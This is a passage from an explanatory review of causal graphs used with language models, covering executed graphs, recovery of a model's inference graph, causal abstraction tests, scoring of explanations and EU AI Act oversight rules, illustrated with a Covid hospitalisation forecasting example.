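*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) executes graphs that are meant to be causal, but gives the model much more freedom. The input is a question about whether a change in one factor makes an outcome more or less likely. The language model writes a new graph for each question, without an expert. It proposes up to three effects of each factor it expands and marks each effect as an increase or a decrease. It keeps the two most promising factors at each level and stops when it reaches the outcome or has gone four levels deep.

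A program then lists the paths from cause to outcome. The model rejects any path that contradicts the question's premise and scores each remaining arrow from 0 to 1, according to whether changing its cause would change its effect. The program multiplies the scores along each path and discards any path whose product is below 0.6. If every arrow scores 0.9, the program keeps a path of four arrows (0.66) but discards a path of five (0.59).

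The Covid graph can illustrate the last step, with invented scores. Suppose the question is whether higher vaccination coverage makes hospitalisations more or less likely:

| Path | Signs | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination → immunity → hospitalisations | + − | 0.81 | Less |
| Vaccination → immunity → cases → hospitalisations | + − + | 0.65 | Less |
| Vaccination → restrictions → hospitalisations | − − | 0.64 | More |

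The third path is not in the expert's graph. It represents a government that relaxes its rules as coverage rises, which leads to more admissions. The path's two negative links combine into a positive effect, so it counts against the other paths. The evidence for "less" adds up to 1.46 and the evidence for "more" to 0.64, so the graph's answer is "less".

The system also calculates its confidence in that answer from the two totals, W⁺ and W⁻, and the number of paths, n:

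confidence = |W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + n)

Here the confidence is 0.82 / 2.10 × log 4, or about 0.54. Without the third path it would be 1.10. The model also gives its own answer after seeing the paths. If the two answers differ, the model's answer is used when the confidence is below a threshold, and the graph's answer is used otherwise.

With three small models and three sets of questions, the system's accuracy ranged from 60% to 87%, and it beat the best of the other prompting methods by 1 to 28.5 percentage points. These results should be discounted somewhat. Lan and colleagues report the best of several attempts. When the models answered directly, four of their nine scores were below 50%, which is worse than guessing between the two options. In the medical questions, the correct answers came from associations in patient records, which need not be causal. In another set, they came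 from multiplying signs along a path, so their correctness depends on the same rule that the system uses.

The arithmetic would work just as well on an expert's graph. The expert could then correct an arrow once for all questions, instead of facing a new graph for each one.

In *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026), the language model can recommend a policy, but scientific simulators, not the model, calculate each policy's effects. The model explains the results using a graph of each simulator's mechanisms, and it can test an explanation by running a simulator again. Suppose the explanation is that closing schools works mainly by stopping children from infecting each other. If closures reduce the epidemic's peak just as much in a simulation without infection between children, the explanation is wrong. This tests the explanation only against the simulator, which may itself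 be wrong about the epidemic.

A tool that let experts draw the graph themselves and forced a model to follow it would be closer to what a health department needs. *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, but its only experiment doesn't use a language model. The experiment compared two simple statistical formulas on artificial data in which a misleading variable pointed to the right answer in the training data and the wrong one in the test data. The formula that ignored this variable was right 94.4% of the time, and the one that used it 70.0%. This shows the value of leaving out a variable already known to be misleading, but the experiment didn't test whether experts can identify such variables or whether a language model would follow their graph.

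### The same arrow in two systems

The Vermont example shows the difference between the two kinds of graph. If the expert deletes the arrow from reported cases to hospitalisations in EGO-Prompt, the predictor may change its answer to "stable" or keep "moderate increasing", and the design does not determine which answer it gives.

In an executed version, the model would copy the relevant facts from the description and a program would calculate the forecast. The expert would have to supply the size of each effect. With invented sizes, the rule might be:

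next week's change = 0.5 × latest change in hospitalisations + 0.02 × latest change in cases − 0.4 if immunity is rising rapidly

Hospitalisations rose by 1.2 in the latest week and cases rose by 58.6 to 398.7, so the three terms are 0.6, 1.2 and −0.4. Their sum is 1.4, which means "moderate increasing". Deleting the arrow from cases removes the second term and leaves 0.2, so the program outputs "stable" every time it runs.

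Deleting the arrow always removes its contribution, but it doesn't always change the label. If hospitalisations had risen by 3.0, the forecast would have been 2.3 with the arrow and 1.1 without it, and both count as moderate. Mistaken deletions always take effect too, so an expert who wrongly deleted this arrow would guarantee a wrong forecast for Vermont, where the correct label is "moderate increasing". EGO-Prompt's predictor, by contrast, might have been unaffected by the deletion and given the correct label.

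### What execution costs

Someone has to find a size for each of the Covid graph's thirteen arrows and set thresholds for phrases such as "high hospitalization levels". Language models can draft rules from a detailed guideline, but the expert's eight sentences give them much less to work from. Luo and colleagues say they have not measured the effort needed to write, check and maintain their graphs. A health department could instead estimate the sizes from the 5,200 past records. It would then have an ordinary statistical forecast in which the language model does little more than copy numbers, so it should ask whether it needs the language model.

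An executed graph's answer also depends on the values the model extracts from the text. If the model copied 398.7 as 298.7, cases would appear to have fallen by 41.4 and the formula would give −0.6, or "stable". A model that chose the label directly might avoid this error, because the description also reports a sharp increase. In MedDEx, the same program's agreement with clinicians fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when Lu and colleagues replaced the structured form and the calculated stage with a free-text profile and the model's guess at the stage.

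Small reading errors can accumulate. A model that answers each question correctly 98% of the time would get ten in a row right only 82% of the time, if its errors were independent. A model can also repeat the same misunderstanding across cases. In 11 of the 15 thyroid cases that Jev got wrong with the graph, it treated "ill-defined margins" or an "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", a sign of higher risk. Zhou and Chen could find this pattern because the graph made irregular margins a separate question. They suggest that definitions should contrast these terms explicitly.

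*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with invented patient notes. Its program works through a guideline by asking GPT-4o yes-or-no questions. For headaches, the program found every patient who needed a referral, but it also referred about 21 of the 30 who didn't, often because it mishandled phrases such as "no red flag symptoms". Its F1 for referral was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for a program that referred everyone. Its F1 for choosing the correct action for each headache patient was much lower, at 0.44.

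Some cases fit no rule. MedDEx assigns a patient without metastases who matches none of the earlier scenarios to the last one, which is for tumours that surgeons can remove. A program should instead be able to stop and refer such a case to a person. The laboratory backlog in Vermont would cause a similar problem. If the description noted that many of the reported cases came from old tests, an unconstrained model might discount the rise, but the formula has no term for backlogs and would count every case.

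Requiring a model to follow a graph can make its answers less accurate. On masses near the ovaries, GPT-4o was right in 99 of 117 cases when it read passages from the guideline and reasoned freely, but in 92 when it answered the graph's questions. Accuracy also fell on some tasks when Somov and colleagues had a tool calculate answers from a model's own checklist or query.

### What a logged path proves

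The log of an executed graph faithfully records the calculation, because the program took those steps. This makes mistakes easier to locate. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, another system had missed a cancerous lymph node, and its recorded reading of the patient showed where the error began. But a reader can't tell from the log why a model answered yes to a particular question, or whether the graph's arrows are true.

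Lan and colleagues print a case in which the arrows are plainly false. The question is whether Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, is more or less likely in a patient who has not noticed any new fatigue or aches. The correct answer is "less", and the system gave it after finding three paths:

1. No new fatigue lowers overall health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. The net effect is "less".
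2. No new fatigue increases risk factors for Chagas disease, which make the disease more likely. The net effect is "more".
3. No new fatigue increases those risk factors, which raise the probability of infection, which makes Chagas disease less likely. The net effect is "less".

Both arrows in the first path have the wrong sign, and the two errors cancel out. The third path ends with the claim that a patient who is more likely to be infected is less likely to have the disease. The language model that proposed the arrows nevertheless scored them between about 0.9 and 1.0. If an expert corrected only the last arrow of the third path, two of the three paths would point to "more" and, with roughly equal weights, the graph's answer would change from right to wrong.

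## What the expert's graph leaves hidden about the model

In EGO-Prompt, the expert graph is only one influence on a forecast. The graph model and the predictor also use the case description and what they learned in training, so an expert who wants to know why the answer was "moderate increasing" may not find every cause in the graph.

### Where else the answer can come from

The graph model chooses which of the eight statements apply to Vermont and how strongly to word them. The expert can read the guidance but can't tell from it why a statement is missing. The model may have classified it as not applying to Vermont, or may have left it out just to keep the list short. The wording matters too, because "cases nearly doubled" would probably push the predictor further towards an increase than "cases rose".

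The predictor can also take facts directly from the description. Besides carrying forward last week's rise, it could treat Vermont's voting record as a sign of how cautious residents are and expect fewer admissions. The expert's graph wouldn't show this, because it doesn't mention voting.

Even the layout of a text can affect a language model's answer. When Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had models choose the better of two replies to a Reddit question, swapping the order of the replies changed the choice in over 30% of cases. A forecasting model could similarly give extra weight to whichever block of the description comes last.

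Training may supply specific knowledge of Vermont as well as the general knowledge that can fill in for a deleted arrow. The pandemic data are older than the models, so a model that identified the state and the week might reproduce what happened next from its training data. Researchers could test for this by removing names and dates, altering the figures slightly and checking whether accuracy falls.

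Finally, neither the graph nor the guidance shows how the model computes its prediction. Two models could give Vermont the same label and explanation even if one weighed rising cases against rising immunity and the other matched the description to similar passages from its training.

### Recovering a graph of the model's own inference

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues try to draw the graph that an expert graph is often mistaken for, one that runs from the text through the model's concepts to its prediction. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's description and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The method has four steps:

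1. The model labels every description. The researchers keep these labels even when they are wrong, because they want to explain the model and not the illness.
2. The model reads the descriptions in small batches and proposes concepts that separate the labels, such as fever. It then reports which diseases, if any, each concept supports in each description. A program discards concepts that seldom help to tell the diseases apart.
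3. The model rewrites the descriptions to change one concept at a time. For example, a headache that gets worse in the light becomes a headache that began this morning. The program accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changes and at most one or two others change with it. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next, which produces combinations of symptoms that were rare or absent in the original data.
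4. An algorithm looks for statistical dependence among the concepts and labels in all these texts, and draws arrows. It may draw cycles, since a model's inferences need not run in one direction.

For the Covid task, the model might propose "surge in cases" as a concept. A rewrite would lower Vermont's latest case figure from 398.7 to about 220, adjust the description of the trend to match, and change nothing else. If similar rewrites for many states often changed the forecast, the recovered graph would probably have an arrow from the surge to the forecast.

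Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to three models and three tasks, using 1,448 invented patient descriptions, 2,096 film reviews and 395 Reddit examples. They drew a separate graph for each Reddit question, because a good answer about nutrition has little in common with one about programming.

In the medical task, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two added fatigue, but the arrows differed between models. For film reviews, the only concept in all three lists was "enjoyment". Some of this variation may come from the procedure, because the researchers extracted the concepts only once per model, and a different grouping of texts might have produced others.

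Nobody has a true graph of these models to compare with the results. The researchers instead checked whether the concepts with arrows to the label predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. These are the percentages of the models' own labels that a simple statistical formula predicted correctly, first from the graph's direct causes and then, on average, from other sets:

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Reddit replies |
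|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67 / 61 | 80 / 77 | 79 / 74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67 / 59 | 84 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 / 56 | 80 / 75 | 64 / 62 |
| Guessing | 33 | 50 | 50 |

The direct causes did better in every comparison, by two to eight points, but the test favours them because it excludes any set that contains all the direct causes along with other concepts. If every concept in a graph had an arrow to the label, the direct causes would be compared only with smaller sets, which usually predict less well. A concept can also predict the label without causing it. Fever could predict the label "influenza" even if the model based its decision on muscle aches, which often accompany fever.

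In the medical task, the direct causes failed to reproduce about a third of the labels. The formula may have been too simple, or the model may have used parts of the text that none of the concepts covered. The method can't detect the use of such text because it assumes that the text affects the prediction only through the concepts. A graph recovered from the Covid forecasts would therefore miss the tendency to carry forward last week's rise, unless the model happened to propose "last week's rise" as a concept.

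The concept values come from the model's replies to a separate prompt. Both they and the label depend on the text, so they can agree without either affecting the other. Rewriting a description shows that the words about fever matter, but not that the model reasons from an internal concept of fever. The limit on side effects could also hide important arrows. If changing one concept really changed the values the model gives for three others, the program would reject the rewrites that showed it.

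As the number of rewritten texts grew, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while those for gpt-oss kept differing by a few arrows. Checking for such changes helps show whether there were enough texts, but a graph that stops changing can still be wrong.

### Comparing the model's graph with the expert's

To compare a recovered graph with an expert's, someone first has to match the nodes. A model might combine cases and hospitalisations into a single concept, such as "worsening outbreak", that corresponds to two of the expert's nodes. It also helps to recover the model's graph twice, with and without the expert graph in the prompt. The results might look like this (the entries are invented):

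| Arrow | Expert's graph | Model without it | Model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases → hospitalisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staffing conditions → restrictions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vaccination → immunity | Yes | No | No |
| How the state voted → forecast | No | Yes | Yes |

The expert's graph and the model's both connect cases and hospitalisations, but the model used that relation before the expert's graph was added to the prompt. The arrow from staffing conditions is better evidence that the expert's graph had an effect, because it appears only when that graph is in the prompt. The missing arrow from vaccination could mean that the model did not use that part of the expert's graph, or that the method failed to detect a weak effect. The arrow from voting would be the most useful discovery for a health department, which could remove the voting record from the descriptions and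 see whether the forecasts improve.

A difference between the model's graph and the expert's doesn't necessarily mean that the model has made a mistake. Infections cause admissions, but a model can reasonably infer from high admissions that many people were infected two weeks earlier. A graph of that inference would have an arrow from admissions to infections, the reverse of the expert's. Doctors reason the same way when they infer an illness from its symptoms.

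### Values that don't follow the theory

*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference between a graph based on theory and the behaviour of two small language models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. The researchers gave the models a questionnaire about 17 values, including resilience and religiousness. The models answered in 100 invented roles and once with no role, while the researchers amplified one of 25 internal features at a time. An algorithm drew a causal graph for each model from the resulting 2,525 sets of scores.

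For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Kang and colleagues then used new roles and questions to test both kinds of graph. When one value changed, they counted how often other values changed too, depending on whether the graph had a path to them. The table gives percentages:

| Model and method of change | Recovered graph: path / no path | Theory graph: path / no path |
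|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new role | 69 / 56 | 51 / 60 |
| Gemma, internal feature | 57 / 51 | 43 / 53 |
| Llama, new role | 57 / 47 | 45 / 50 |
| Llama, internal feature | 74 / 46 | 49 / 55 |

In all four tests, the values that the theory graph predicted would change did so less often than those it predicted would stay the same. Reversing the graph's predictions would have been a better way to predict the side effects of changing a value.

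The recovered graphs did better, but about half the values without a path still changed. One reason is that a new role alters many values at once, on average 14.6 of the 17 for Gemma, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing any one of them. Amplifying an internal feature changed only about four.

The result is weak evidence about Schwartz's theory, because the theory describes people and because GPT-4o turned it into arrows that psychologists might have drawn differently. But it shows that a graph based on a respected source can still describe a model poorly. A health department could test the Covid graph the same way, by changing the vaccination figures in many descriptions. If the model's statements about immunity and cases changed no more often than its statements about staffing, the expert's arrows would not describe its reasoning.

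### Looking for the graph inside the model

Causal abstraction is a more direct test of whether a graph describes a model's computation. As a model processes a text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The test is whether some part of these activations plays the same role in the model as a node does in the graph.

The graph must be exact enough to give an answer, so suppose we use the executed version of the Vermont example, whose formula predicted a rise of 1.4.

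We run the model on Vermont, where cases rose by 58.6, and on a state where they fell by 20. We then take the activations that we think represent the change in cases in the second run, copy them into the first, and let the model finish its forecast for Vermont. With a change of −20, the contribution from cases drops from 1.2 to −0.4, so the formula gives −0.2, which means "stable". If the model also switches from "moderate increasing" to "stable", the swap supports the graph. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of texts and report how often the model's answer matches the graph's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

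*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that researchers have to propose a complete algorithm before they study the model, which limits the method to tasks where they can specify one. The Covid graph's eight sentences aren't a complete algorithm until someone adds effect sizes. Researchers also need access to the model's activations, which rules out commercial models such as GPT-4o mini unless the provider cooperates.

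The main objection concerns how researchers find the right activations. A model may spread one idea across thousands of activations, so researchers train a mapping that picks out a combination of them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer of the network preserves all the information in the input.

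They also demonstrated the problem with a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. When the mapping was complicated, language models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of swaps. These models had learned nothing, so the match came from the mapping.

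The match no longer held when the test sentences used names that the mapping had not seen in training. A study of Covid forecasts should therefore train the mapping on some states and test it on others. Many researchers also allow only linear mappings, which rotate or stretch the activations and can't do much computation of their own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this restriction by noting that no pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. However, researchers who look mainly for linear representations are unlikely to find non-linear ones.

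Linear mappings can also find relations that the model doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Parasite Features*. Suppose one pattern in the activations reflects how a state voted but doesn't affect the forecast, while a second, unrelated pattern raises or lowers it. A mapping can combine the two, so that copying the voting pattern from one state to another also activates the second pattern and changes the forecast. The swaps would then suggest that the model forecasts from votes, although it never does so without them.

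They deliberately produced this effect by linking the gender of a sentence's subject to whether its verb was singular or plural, a rule English doesn't have. A second example is more worrying because the proposed graph was sensible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one into the tens column. If Llama 3.1 8B does this too, replacing its carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a linear mapping that produced changes of this kind.

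Then they deleted the activations the mapping had identified. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that it hardly relied on them, but this isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They could also make the same signal shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which carrying doesn't require. Anyone who claims to have found an expert's node inside a model should try deleting it as well as swapping it.

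A single score can also hide which inputs a graph fits. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a logic task whose answer is "true" if conditions A and B both hold, or if C holds. They tested whether part of the activations represented the answer, and 78% of the swaps matched. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, the best group consisted mostly of inputs where A and B did not both hold. For those inputs the answer depends only on C, so this part was probably tracking C rather than the whole answer. If each condition holds independently half the time, a part that tracked only C would match in about 81% of swaps, close to the observed 78%.

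The same grouping could show in which weeks the Covid graph describes a model well.

### Scoring explanations against an expert's reasoning

Comparing a model's written explanation with an expert's reasoning is much easier than studying the model's activations. Someone converts the explanation into arrows and counts how many also appear in the expert's graph of the same case. If the expert's graph for Vermont has five arrows and the model's explanation has four, three of which match, then precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67.

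This measures how closely the explanation resembles what an expert would say. It can expose false medical claims and missing considerations, which matters if doctors or students will read the explanation. It doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. If a model simply carried forward last week's rise, it could get zero for explaining that truthfully and full marks for giving a textbook account of immunity and infection instead.

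EGO-Prompt's guidance would have an unfair advantage in such a test because the graph model can copy the expert's arrows from its prompt. Wang, Du and colleagues found that their rubrics agreed with human scores, but such agreement wouldn't solve the problem either, because people are judging plausibility.

We can know the true graph of the data without knowing how a model connects the concepts in it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' medical descriptions came from a known causal graph, and the models' concepts closely matched its symptoms. This shows that the models could recognise the symptoms in the text, but the three models connected them in different ways.

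### What European law would require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including software for robot-assisted surgery, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. A weekly forecast for a whole region probably isn't high-risk, but a system that decided which patients to treat first in an emergency would be.

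The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to understand its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with clear instructions that cover details such as its purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, override its output and stop it.

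These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed the original dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

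A readable expert graph would help with both articles, since users could see which medical assumptions the system received and object to them. The graph alone wouldn't satisfy either article, because users would also need to know how accurate the forecasts are and how much they vary between runs, and be able to reject a forecast as well as edit the graph. The graph could make compliance harder if the instructions presented it as the reason for each forecast, because users would misinterpret the output.

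Neither article explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model's internal computation, so a provider could probably comply without recovering the model's own graph, as long as it explained in the instructions that the expert's graph is only advisory. It is uncertain how much detail regulators will expect. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Meanwhile, a provider could include edit-test results in the instructions, so that a hospital would know how often correcting an arrow changes the forecast.
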